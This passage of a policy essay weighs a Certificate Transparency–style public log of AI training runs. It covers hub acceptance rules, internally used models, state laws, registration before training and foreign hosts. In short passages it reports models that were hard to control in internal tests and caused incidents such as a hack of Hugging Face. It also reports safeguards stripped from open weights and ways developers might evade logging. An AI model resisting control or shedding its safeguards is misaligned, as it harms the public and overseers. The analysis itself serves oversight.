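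The cut-off date is easier to set than it was for certificates, because the hub records when it receives a file and the developer cannot backdate the upload. Hashing the weights already in circulation for an exemption list would also be practical. Files in one format popular for home use total 2.56 petabytes, according to Faisal. At the speed that Meiklejohn and colleagues measured for the largest Llama model, one machine could hash them all in about 25 days.

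The hub would also have to accept new fine-tunes of exempt models, so it would need to let their parent chains end at a listed hash. A developer could abuse this by claiming that a secretly trained model descended from an exempt one. The hub could test whether the two models were related, but if it refused every model that failed the output test Li and colleagues applied, it would wrongly reject models from about one in eleven honest developers.

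Chrome began by withholding a small privilege, and hubs could do the same. Kaggle and NGC already tell users which models are signed. Hubs might next rank unlogged models lower in search results, then show a warning before download, and finally refuse new uploads. It would make sense to start with the developers of large base models, because there are few of them, they have staff who can deal with the log, and millions of fine-tuned and quantised versions could then point to their records. A hub could also write the parent record automatically when someone quantises a model with its own tools.

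Some uploads by honest developers would still fail, often because someone had converted a file after signing it or had used a log the hub did not recognise. If the failure rate were 0.5%, as it was for the connections on which Chrome first enforced its general rule, a check of every public repository on Hugging Face would reject about 16,000 of them. The rate would probably be higher at first, since CAs had professional staff and years of warning. A student who fine-tunes a model on a borrowed machine may have no way to produce an attestation.

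A hub could run the checks for several months without enforcing them and tell uploaders which ones they would have failed. It could then accept a plain signature for small fine-tuning jobs and require stronger evidence only for large ones. This would help students, but a dishonest developer could describe a large job as a small one. Any rule strict enough to catch violators will probably also block some legitimate uploads, so uploaders would need a quick way to appeal to a person.

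### Hubs' power over open research

A compulsory receipt would give hubs another reason to turn researchers away, and Hugging Face already makes such decisions case by case with little explanation. NVIDIA's planned purchase of Hugging Face makes this more serious. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a US Justice Department inquiry into whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI. As of 4 December, NVIDIA still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026).

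Huang has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need NVIDIA hardware to use it. A logging rule could undermine that promise without formally breaking it. If Hugging Face required hardware attestation, its owner would also be selling much of the hardware that could produce the attestation. A researcher with older or rival chips would still be allowed to upload a model but might be unable to provide the required evidence.

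Research could suffer too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is supposed to protect. Stokel-Walker's article describes how Andrew Arditi and colleagues discovered in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request. They needed access to the weights to do this, and other people have since used the discovery to strip safeguards from models. A hub that blocked every altered model without a full record would hinder both the researchers and the people stripping safeguards.

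Supporters of the rule can answer that a receipt check is easier to contest than a decision at the hub's sole discretion. The hashes, signatures and log entries are public, so a researcher whom the hub refused could repeat the check and show that the hub had made a mistake. A log would also accept a record for an unpopular model, just as CT logs accept false certificates. But these features protect researchers only if the hub promises to accept every model that passes the check. If the hub keeps its general right to remove content, the rule only gives it another reason to refuse a model.

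The most important decisions are which logs to accept and what evidence is sufficient, and a body independent of the hub could make both. CT is a poor precedent here because other browsers rely on Google's list of logs. For models, a standards body could publish the list and would have to accept evidence from several makes of chip. The body would also need seats for smaller developers, because large developers could otherwise set requirements that only they could afford.

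Researchers could still publish elsewhere if a hub turned them away. Pirate Face offers open models as torrents, which users download from one another's computers, and advertises that nobody can take them down. Its catalogue includes models with their safeguards removed. Torrents limit the harm a hub could do to open research, but they also give developers a way to release unlogged models.

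## Models kept inside the developer or deployed privately

A company that runs its own certificate authority (CA) can install that CA's root on its employees' machines, and Chrome will then accept the CA's certificates without log receipts. Such a company could not follow the logging rule even if it wanted to. As the Chromium project's *Certificate Transparency* documentation explains, public logs refuse certificates from CAs that browsers do not trust by default. (Chromium is the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome.)

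Model weights can similarly fall outside an acceptance rule. The need premise is that every covered run produces weights whose owner needs a gatekeeper to accept them. But a developer that keeps a model for its own staff doesn't need anyone to accept it, and one that supplies a few chosen customers needs only those customers to accept it.

### Certificates that stay inside a company

Companies mostly want the exemption for privacy. A log entry publishes the domain names in a certificate, and a name such as merger-talks.example.com could give away a secret. Chrome does not let CAs hide names in publicly trusted certificates, because attackers and dishonest CAs could hide false certificates the same way. The Chromium project recommends a private CA instead. A company can also log a wildcard certificate for `*.internal.example.com`, which covers every name of that form and reveals only the shared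 part.

Administrators can turn off the Certificate Transparency check on machines they manage, either for particular domains or for certificates that a CA has issued to a particular organisation. Google describes such cases as rare.

This does little harm on the web, because an unlogged certificate works only on machines that someone has set up to accept it. If a company's CA issues a false certificate for google.com, browsers outside the company reject it. The company could use the certificate to read its employees' traffic, but it controls their machines and could do the same with monitoring software. People outside the company never rely on the certificate, so they lose little by being unable to inspect it.

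A model that only its developer uses can still harm outsiders. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, attributes several serious incidents to unreleased models, including the hacking of Hugging Face. Hugging Face would be the most important hub under the proposal, but refusing uploads could not have protected it, because nobody had uploaded the model. The danger can also arise before anyone uses a model for ordinary work. Mills's sources say the strongest models were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests.

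### Models that only the developer uses

In August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed a model, which it calls Model 2, that it had no plans to release. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, the company's top model. Staff used both models heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also mentions a Model 1, which Anthropic did not expect to deploy widely even among its own staff.

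An acceptance rule would reach Model 2 only indirectly. If Anthropic trained a public model on data from Model 2, a strict binding premise would require the public model's record to list Model 2. But if staff used Model 2 only to write code, it would not appear in any training record, however much that code contributed to later models.

A developer can also publish what a model produces without giving anyone access to the model. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing which model found it, so a journal has little reason to ask for a log receipt. The same is largely true for buyers of a software patch or a new chemical compound. A developer could therefore earn money from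 an internal model by selling its results.

### Whether rising costs make internal models unlikely

Aarne and Petrie accept that a developer might train a forbidden model purely for its own use, but they give a reason to think few large models will stay internal. If the cost of training the best models keeps growing, companies will be less willing to spend so much on something they cannot offer to the public. Governments might then be satisfied with checking public models, on the assumption that these represent the state of the art.

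The argument compares two decisions. Let C be the cost of a run, I the value of using the model internally and R the profit from releasing it. A developer that intends to release the model will go ahead if

I + R > C

and one that intends to keep it will go ahead only if

I > C

As C rises, internal-only runs stop being worthwhile first, provided that I does not rise as quickly. That condition may not hold. Suppose a run costs $1 billion and the developer spends $8 billion a year on research. A model that makes the research 5% more productive is worth about $400 million a year and pays for itself in two and a half years. If the gain is 25%, it pays for itself in six months. Anthropic told Axios's readers little about the value of Model 2, but heavy use for coding and data generation suggests that I is no longer small. The company also saw signs that its models were getting better at automated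 research.

The argument applies to the decision to start a run. Once the developer has spent the money, it will weigh the profit from release against the risks, and it may keep a model it meant to sell. Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen sources, found that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

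A debate among staff is weaker evidence than a decision. Both companies also have strong reasons to sell. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast. Model 2 is also an imperfect counterexample, because Anthropic has not said what it cost. If it started from an existing model, the extra training may have been cheap. Aarne and Petrie were also thinking of runs that break an agreed rule and have to be hidden, whereas Anthropic itself disclosed Model 2.

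Their further assumption, that public models represent the state of the art, is weaker. Mills's sources say both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than any they have released. At best, public models show what the leading developers could do some months earlier.

Some covered runs can also be inexpensive even as costs at the frontier rise. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, counts only a handful of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations today but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If the threshold stays fixed while computation gets cheaper, more companies will be able to afford a covered run without releasing the model. A government may not need to recover the cost at all, and Aarne and Petrie themselves warn that states might continue an AI race in secret.

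### Supply to chosen customers

When a model is deployed privately, the customer can act as a gatekeeper by refusing a model that has no receipt. A customer that receives the weights can check them against the log, but one that uses the model over the internet has to rely on an attestation from the server.

A customer may have little reason to insist on public logging. A website owner can easily switch CAs, but when a developer offers its strongest model to 20 selected companies, one that makes difficult demands can lose its place to another that wants access. The customer may also prefer secrecy. An intelligence agency, for example, would not want a public log to show that a developer had trained a model for it.

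A log entry could balance disclosure and secrecy, as wildcard certificates do, by giving the developer's name, the date and the amount of computation, but only hashes of the purpose, the data and the design. Monitors would learn that a large run had taken place, but not whom it served. The entry would still reveal a good deal if a small developer had one well-known customer, because monitors could guess whom the run was for.

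Some private deployment is a step towards public release. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. A hub or host that applied the rule at the broad release would still obtain the training record. But the record would never appear if the developer kept supplying the model privately or offered only products built on it. Mills says that some people already favour the second arrangement for frontier models.

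### Experimental and failed runs

Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release". This does not mean that it carries out many covered runs. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and makes 30 versions of it, using 10<sup>24</sup> operations for each. Together, the versions add only 15% to the computation, but each is above a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations if the rule counts cumulative computation.

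A log could hold a full record for each base model and a short entry for each version of it. The short entries would be meant to stop a developer from describing a dangerous experiment as one more variant of a model it had already logged. They might also fill the log with trivial experiments. Requiring a new entry only when a version adds, say, 10<sup>25</sup> operations would reduce the clutter, but it would miss some of the most worrying changes to a model, which need far less computation.

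Failed runs raise the question of whether to count planned or completed computation. A run planned for 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations that fails after 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> never crosses the threshold, although it may have occupied thousands of chips for weeks and produced usable weights. If only completed computation counts, a developer can stop just short of the threshold and call the run a failure.

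Logging failed runs would also help with compute accounting. If failed runs took 15% of a data centre's chip-hours in a quarter, a verifier would have to account for that 15% before ruling out a hidden run. Log entries made during those runs would be better evidence than a later explanation from the developer.

### The months between training and release

A rule that requires logging only at release produces no entry while the developer trains and tests the model. If training takes 90 days and testing another 120, the first entry may appear 210 days after the run began. The developer can use the weights as soon as they work, whereas a certificate is of little use until a log has issued a receipt for it.

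OpenAI delayed Astra in August 2026 after finding that it posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The delay was presumably good for the public. But under a release-time rule, the more dangerous a model seems, the longer a careful developer will test it before release, and the longer it will be missing from the log. People outside OpenAI knew about Astra during the delay because the company chose to tell them.

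Release may also come too late for the record to be much use. A regulator might want a test before staff connect a model to the company's own systems, or before the company uses it to help train its successor. By the time a hub receives the weights, both may have happened months earlier.

### What current laws require

California, New York and Illinois all have laws that cover developers' internal use of AI models. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting later fine-tuning, and most of their requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act is organised around putting products on the market.

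| Law | First public document about a model | What authorities receive about internal use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Transparency report, by the time of deployment | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The same, and a statement identifying the developer |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act, from January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | The same | The same as New York, and a redacted yearly audit |
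| EU AI Act | Summary of training content, once the model is on the market | Probably nothing, if the use is purely internal |

California's definition of deployment covers supplying a model privately, even to one customer. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a copy of the act, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes making a model available to third parties mainly for development or evaluation, so whether a trusted-tester programme counts depends on what the testers mostly do.

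A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, but internal use does not trigger the public report. According to *SB 53* (2025), a September 2025 analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed the assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements as one of several changes to answer opponents.

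Neither document would serve as a training record. The summaries concern risks and need not list runs, so the state could receive them without learning how many covered runs a developer had carried out. The public report includes a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but the act does not require it to include a hash, the amount of computation or the name of a parent model.

New York's legislature settled the final terms of its law in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law but adds a duty that begins earlier. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the developer must renew it at least every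 two years. It does not have to mention individual training runs, so a company could carry out ten covered runs under one statement.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the signed law, contains a similar disclosure rule. The signed law keeps the internal-use summaries, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). It also requires a yearly independent audit, which California and New York do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Under the engrossed text, auditors could see all the materials they reasonably needed, including unredacted ones. They would be in a good position to compare a list of training runs with the developer's computing records, but the text requires them only to determine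 whether the developer has complied with the act.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models apply once a developer places a model on the EU market. Recital 97 of the AI Act excludes a developer's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It would be hard to decide whether this exclusion covers Model 2, because the model writes code and generates data for a company that sells AI services.

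Article 52 comes closer to a duty to log individual runs. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the duty can arise before training ends. But the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so it is doubtful whether the article binds a developer that never intends to do so.

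### Registration before training

The most direct fix is to require developers to log each covered run before it starts. New York could do this by adding planned runs to its disclosure statement. The requirement would cover internal, private and failed runs, and runs would no longer go unlogged until release. Like any legal duty, it would work only if the state could find and punish violations. New York's general penalties are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine would add 0.1% to the cost of a $1 billion run. By contrast, an unlogged certificate is nearly worthless because Chrome refuses it.

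Hubs and hosts could enforce part of the same requirement by accepting a model only if its log entry was older than its training. A developer could not add the entry later, so it would have to register every run that might produce something it wanted to release. If it thinks an experiment has a 5% chance of leading to a release worth $1 billion, registration is worth $50 million on average. The developer will then register unless it expects to lose more than that by doing so, for example by revealing its plans to competitors. In the 20-run example, the developers of the five abandoned runs may well have hoped to release the resulting models, so those runs would probably be logged.

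Medical journals have applied a rule of this kind to clinical trials. From 2005, the members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors refused to publish a new trial unless its organisers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. Registrations in the main US registry rose by about 73% between May and October of that year. Because researchers had to register before they knew the results, the registry also included trials that failed. Companies that did not care about publication could still ignore the rule, and in 2007 Congress required registration by law for many trials of drugs and medical devices.

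A gatekeeper would need proof that the entry really came first. One possible method uses the log itself:

1. The developer logs the planned size, place and dates of the run, with a hash of the code.
2. The log publishes a signed tree head that covers the entry.
3. The developer uses that tree head as the random seed for the starting weights.
4. At release, the gatekeeper has someone recompute the starting weights and replay a sample of the early training.

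Nobody can predict the tree head, so a developer cannot start from the right weights before making the entry. A run that begins from an existing model could use the tree head to fix the order of the data. The method has the same weakness as other records of training, because a developer could register a second run and train it on the answers of an unlogged teacher model.

Developers might also register runs they never carry out, to keep their options open or to make real plans harder to spot. Each entry would therefore need a closing statement of whether the developer had finished, abandoned or never started the run, and whether it had kept the weights. Monitors could then ask about entries that went too long without one.

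Even so, the hubs' refusal would not affect a developer that was certain it would never release a model. The only refusal that could affect that developer is one that stops an unregistered job from starting, whether a cloud company declines the job or the chip blocks it, and a government would probably have to require either.

### First use and customer contracts

The log entry could instead be required later, when staff first use a model for real work. This would spare developers from logging every failure and catch models like Model 2 soon after training. California's law already asks large developers to explain how they review a decision to use a model "extensively internally", though it does not define the phrase. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the company's review before internal deployment, so at least one developer already has a point at which it could make the entry.

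The boundary between testing and use would be hard to enforce. Developers use unfinished models to generate data, mark other models' answers and look for faults in code, and they could call much of this testing. A company's own software could block any model without a receipt, which would technically be an acceptance rule. But the company's administrators could switch off this check, as administrators can with Chrome's, so in practice a duty at first use would depend on inspection and penalties. Such a duty would also not address harm during training and testing. Anthropic's spokesperson seemed to have this harm in mind when telling Mills that the company's responsibility "starts in training".

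When a contract requires a receipt from the log, the customer can refuse a model that lacks one. The simplest clause would cover the supplied model and the models it was derived from, and let the customer cancel if the record proved false. A large customer could also require the developer to log all its covered runs, including those behind models that the customer never sees. If the developer failed to comply, the customer could reject it as a supplier, much as browser makers withdrew trust from Symantec as a whole.

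A broad clause of this kind could cover internal models and failed runs, but the customer could not check compliance from its own copy of the weights. The customer or its auditor would need the right to inspect the developer's computing records. Governments and large banks might obtain such terms, but most other customers probably could not. A developer that sold only results would have to consider such a clause only if the buyers of its proofs, software or drugs began to ask which model had produced them.

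## Foreign hosts and competing lists of trusted authorities

Chrome's logging rule applies equally to Greek and American CAs because the check runs in the user's browser. A model hub can check only the files uploaded to it. Since the refusal premise covers every gatekeeper, one large foreign hub could make it false. Browser makers have an easier task, but even they have lost some reach in Russia and had to defend it in the European Union.

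### Why browser rules cross borders

Four American organisations, Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft, each keep a list of the CAs they trust. According to *Can we agree on the facts about QWACs?*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork, a CA in practice needs to be on all four lists, because otherwise a major browser will reject its certificates. CAs in Japan and Greece log their certificates because visitors to their customers' websites use these browsers, not because a treaty requires it.

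A government that wants to escape the rule has to change which browser its citizens use or the settings on their machines. Kazakhstan tried to change the settings in 2019 by telling people to install a government root certificate, which would have let the state read encrypted traffic without triggering a warning. Chrome exempts locally installed roots from the logging requirement, so the interception would not have appeared in the logs. Tolley, Morse and Crandall recount in *Beyond OS Trust Stores* (2026) that the main browser makers blocked the certificate even on machines where users had installed it. Kazakhstan had no popular browser of its own to offer instead.

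### Russia's state certificates

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the certificate authorities (CAs) DigiCert and Sectigo largely stopped working for Russian websites, according to the American digital-rights group EFF, and some Russian banks lost their existing certificates. The Russian government responded by setting up its own CA. One participant in *Russia preparing for MitM* (2022), a discussion on Mozilla's policy list, wrote that the new CA failed browsers' technical requirements "right away".

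Chrome, Firefox and Safari do not trust the Russian CA, but Yandex Browser does. *The Threat of State-Level Surveillance Using HTTPS Interception* (Dirksen, 2025) puts Yandex's share of the Russian browser market at just over 22%, up from 19% in August 2023. Its worldwide share is below 1%.

Yandex departed from Google's list of trusted CAs but still sets conditions for accepting certificates. According to Yandex's *National certification authority certificates*, the browser at first accepted state certificates only for domains on a public list. For certificates issued after 19 May 2022, it requires an entry in a public log. Under Yandex's *Certificate Transparency policy*, an undated help page, a state certificate needs a receipt from Yandex's own log, and Yandex plans to require a second receipt from another log on its list. The log must be append-only, show everyone the same tree and let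 anyone use its data. For other CAs, Yandex follows Google's policy.

A receipt from one log is weaker evidence than Chrome requires. To intercept traffic secretly, a Russian agency would need a false certificate from the state CA, a receipt from Yandex, and Yandex's help in keeping the entry out of the published tree. Under Chrome's rule, it would need the help of two separate log operators. Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the browser to Russian investors in 2024, and Dirksen assumes that the state now controls it. She also found that some websites presented different certificate chains to different browsers, which could mean interception or just faulty configuration.

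The state's certificates have also spread to software that may not check receipts. Tolley and colleagues examined 1,394 Android apps from RuStore, a Russian app store, and found the state CA's certificates in 399 of them. Among the 100 most popular apps, those containing the certificates accounted for 81% of downloads. The researchers mostly inspected the apps' files rather than running them, so they could not tell how many apps rely on the certificates. An app that relies on them could accept a false certificate that Yandex Browser would refuse.

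In 2026 foreign CAs pushed more Russian sites towards the state's system by revoking their certificates. Kommersant's *У российских сайтов вновь начали отзывать сертификаты безопасности* (2026) reports that about 11,000 certificates belonging to 1,300 Russian organisations have been revoked since June. *HTTPS с геополитическим привкусом* (Antipov, 2026) counts nine CAs that had taken part by mid-September and attributes two-thirds of the revocations to the Japanese company GlobalSign. Some of GlobalSign's customers moved to Harica, a Greek CA, which then began revoking certificates too. Both articles attribute the revocations to stricter sanctions rules at the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body for CAs and browser makers. Meduza's *‘It’s safe, and it won’t affect your device’* (2026) reports that in July the Russian digital ministry urged people with foreign browsers to install the state's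 certificates.

These revocations were unrelated to logging, but they reduce the reach of the logging rule. If no foreign CA will serve a website owner, the owner gains nothing by following the foreign browsers' other rules. Model hubs would face the same problem if they refused a Chinese developer's models because of sanctions but still expected that developer to log its training runs.

### The European dispute over Article 45

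The European Union challenged browser makers through legislation rather than by building a browser. Its eIDAS regulation on electronic identity provides for qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs), which name the organisation behind a website. A CA needs a member state's approval to issue them. Browser makers mostly ignored QWACs after the regulation appeared in 2014, so in 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise them.

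Browser makers and many security researchers objected. Google's *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023) warned that Article 45 would make it harder for browsers to enforce security requirements. An industry statement published by OpenSSF (2023) argued that browsers might have to recognise CAs they had already removed for repeated failures. Certinomis could have been one of them, since Firefox had removed it while it remained on the EU's list. EFF wrote that the law "may even ban browsers from enforcing Certificate Transparency". Supporters accused the critics of spreading disinformation and argued that QWACs would make website owners more accountable (Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues, *EU Policies Meet Global Practices*, 2025).

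The text the European Union adopted in 2024 requires browsers to recognise QWACs and rules out any mandatory requirements beyond those in the article. Read alone, this rule could forbid browsers from requiring log receipts. Article 45a lets browser makers take precautionary measures, but only for substantiated concerns about a security breach or the integrity of identified certificates. They must notify the Commission, the national supervisor, the CA and the certificate's owner. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's status unchanged, it asks the browser maker to end the measures.

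Google imposed a condition on all of Symantec's new certificates because it had lost confidence in how the CA worked. Article 45a probably would not allow such a condition for QWACs, since it deals with particular certificates and leaves the final assessment to a supervisor.

The technical standard has removed much of the conflict. Dikshit and colleagues describe two designs. In the first, the QWAC itself secures the connection, and its CA must be on both the browser's list and a member state's, so the CA still has to satisfy the browser. In the second, an ordinary certificate secures the connection and a separate QWAC confirms who owns the site, so browsers can keep their logging rule for the ordinary certificate.

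The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) adopts this standard for browsers from 6 January 2027. According to its preamble, the flexible arrangements do not affect browser makers' freedom to choose how they secure the web, so Google and the others seem to have kept their logging rules. But a preamble carries less legal weight than an article, and Dikshit and colleagues conclude that many arguments on both sides still depend on how the law is put into practice.

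A government could pass a similar law for model weights, requiring hubs to accept any model that a state-approved body had certified and forbidding them to require anything more. The design with two certificates suggests a compromise in which a hub could display the government's approval beside the log receipt but still refuse a model that had only the approval.

### Chinese models and ModelScope

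Many of the models a Western hub would have to consider refusing are Chinese. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* reports that on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among models with downloadable weights on the Progress Index, which is run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. However, Chinese developers keep the weights of some models private, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which launched in November.

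Alibaba also runs ModelScope, the main Chinese model hub, which it opened in 2022. In mid-2025 it reported that ModelScope had more than 70,000 models and 16 million users. Hugging Face lists far more models, but someone who knows which model they want needs only one working link. China has blocked Hugging Face's website since 2023, so users there already get models elsewhere.

If Hugging Face refused a leading Chinese model, it would also have to refuse everything built on it, because the parent records would be missing. The hub would lose 501 models if 500 Western companies and hobbyists had each fine-tuned that model, although only one developer had failed to log. Those users would have a good reason to move to ModelScope, and other developers would follow them. Google took a similar risk when Chrome began refusing sites that other browsers opened. The other browser makers later adopted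 the same rule, but a hub in China might never do so.

Moonshot would lose something too, since Western companies find and test models on Hugging Face. Whether it agreed to log would probably depend on what the training record had to contain. Providing a date, an amount of computation and some hashes would be a small burden, but Moonshot would be much less willing to let an American auditor replay parts of its training.

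### Torrents and foreign servers

A developer that cannot use any hub can publish its model as a torrent. The developer posts only a short link derived from a hash of the file details, so the model does not first pass through a company that could refuse it. File size is only a modest obstacle. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model take up about 810 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can download in about 18 hours.

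A foreign developer can also keep the weights on its own servers and sell access over the internet. A false certificate has to pass a check in the victim's browser, wherever the attacker is. But when someone uses a hosted model, their browser checks only the website's identity, not the weights behind it. A government could order internet providers to block the service, but users could bypass the block with a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country.

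In the example of 20 covered runs, the log contained the training runs of all eight public models. If the developers of three of those models published only through ModelScope, torrents or foreign servers, the log would contain five runs, or 25% of the total instead of 40%. The weaker conclusion, about public models only, would also fail.

### Possible answers

| Answer | Who has to agree | What it could add to the log | Main way round it |
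| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual recognition of logs | Hubs and log operators in both countries | Models whose developers will log only at home | A lax foreign auditor |
| Conditions on domestic hosts | One government | Foreign models that local businesses want | A host abroad |
| Agreement between states | The main AI powers | Public models everywhere, perhaps all covered runs | Secret data centres, states outside the agreement |
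| Chip licences with a logging condition | States that control chip production | Runs on licensed chips | Smuggled or locally made chips |

#### Recognising foreign logs

A Western hub could accept receipts from a Chinese log, and ModelScope could accept receipts from a Western one. The Western hub would need to trust the Chinese log less if people outside China could read the whole log and check its tree heads. The hub could also require receipts from logs in two different countries, much as Chrome requires them from two operators. Both logs would then have to cooperate to hide an entry. But if the hub specified which two countries, either could keep a model off the hub by withholding a receipt, so it would be safer to accept receipts from any two of several countries.

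A log receipt from China would prove that a training record existed, but the evidence behind the record would be harder to accept, because a Western hub would have to decide whether to believe the Chinese auditor or cloud company that vouched for it. China's existing filing system would not help much, because outsiders cannot read the files.

If many countries recognised one another's auditors, a dishonest developer could choose the least careful one. The web has the same weakness with its CAs. Recognition can spread beyond the EU under Article 45, which lets recognised outside countries, as well as member states, designate CAs that browsers must trust (Internet Governance Project, *Fragmenting the Web*, 2023). An agreement on training records would work better if hubs could still demand more evidence and quickly stop accepting an auditor that had approved false records.

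#### Conditions on domestic hosts

A government could require hosts on its territory to refuse foreign weights that come without a receipt. Many businesses prefer a local host, because it answers faster or because their contracts restrict where customers' data may go. A foreign developer that wanted these businesses as customers would have a reason to log its runs. If two of the three developers in the example agreed to do so, the log would contain seven runs instead of five.

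For models whose developers refused, the government could impose a milder condition, requiring the host to log the hash of the weights with a statement that no training record existed. The public would learn nothing about the training but would at least know which unlogged models local companies were using. Customers could avoid either condition by renting from a foreign host or running the weights on their own machines.

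#### Agreement between states

The narrowest useful agreement would require each state to make its hubs refuse unlogged models. Other states could check compliance from abroad by looking at what those hubs offered. Unlogged models could still spread through torrents and through hubs in countries that had not joined.

An agreement to log every covered run would need much more checking. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to do it. States could start on three of them, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, with relatively little preparation, but it is unclear how well these would work against people determined to keep a secret. The other three are security features inside chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. People could probably circumvent these until researchers had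 made substantial progress.

Rival states would also have to trust the hardware that produced the evidence. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply a security processor for every AI chip, with the device locking if the two processors gave different outputs. A backdoor in one would then not be enough to forge a result. Inspectors could also take finished devices at random and test them to destruction. If 1,000 compromised devices were in circulation and inspectors sampled one device in every thousand, the chance that their sample contained at least one compromised device would be

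1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63%

That might deter a state from tampering on a large scale, but it would offer little protection against a handful of altered chips.

### Controls on chips

The United States has so far concentrated on who may use advanced chips. Chinese developers had been renting NVIDIA chips in other countries. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*).

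Earlier rules had left part of this route open. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement in May. A BIS rule from January 2026 also made applicants for some licences list remote users in China and seven other places. The later November rule extended coverage to non-Chinese-owned data centres with Chinese customers.

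This approach has an advantage over refusal by hubs, because a chip is a physical object that only one buyer can have at a time, and few companies can make the best ones. It can also take effect before a model is trained. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to foreign data centres entirely, according to unnamed sources quoted by *The Business Times* in November 2026. But the rule has no effect on weights that Moonshot has already published, and it does not make anyone disclose how they trained a model. A developer with enough chips of its own can still train in secret and publish the result anywhere.

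BIS could make logging a condition of its chip export licences. A data centre abroad would then have to ensure that its customers logged every covered run on the licensed chips, including failed runs and runs that produced internal models. Model hubs cannot enforce logging for these runs because the weights are never released. But the data centre would have to learn a good deal about its customers' work.

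The United States has also tried to control weights directly. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, says a January 2025 rule covered the export of some advanced models with unpublished weights. In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce some of the rule's new requirements, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The rule was meant to stop valuable American weights from leaving the country, whereas a logging rule would mainly have to deal with unlogged weights coming in, by which time anyone in the world could have copied them.

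### What one country could achieve alone

A country's own developers would find it hard to escape a national rule. The government could require them to log their public models wherever they released them, and fine a company that released an unlogged model through ModelScope. It would have much less power over a foreign developer with no staff, customers or property in the country. But many foreign developers would want customers in a large market such as the United States, and might accept a modest logging requirement to get them.

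The rule would also help buyers choose between models. A bank could use only logged models even if thousands of unlogged ones were available, and an investigator who found a harmful logged model could check its training record. People outside the country could read the same log. However, a criminal could still use an unlogged foreign model against the bank.

A domestic developer might hide a run by releasing the weights anonymously abroad, then downloading them as if they were someone else's. The more unlogged foreign models were in ordinary use, the less suspicion this would attract. Domestic hosts could make the trick less profitable by refusing to host the weights, and investigators could test whether the supposedly foreign model was related to the developer's other models.

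Other countries might copy the rule, as other browser makers copied Chrome's. The first country would bear most of the burden, because it would have to persuade developers to set up the record-keeping and might go without some models in the meantime. A developer that had logged a model for one country could show the same receipt in the next with almost no extra work, provided the second country accepted the same evidence.

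## Checking the log and estimating what is missing from it

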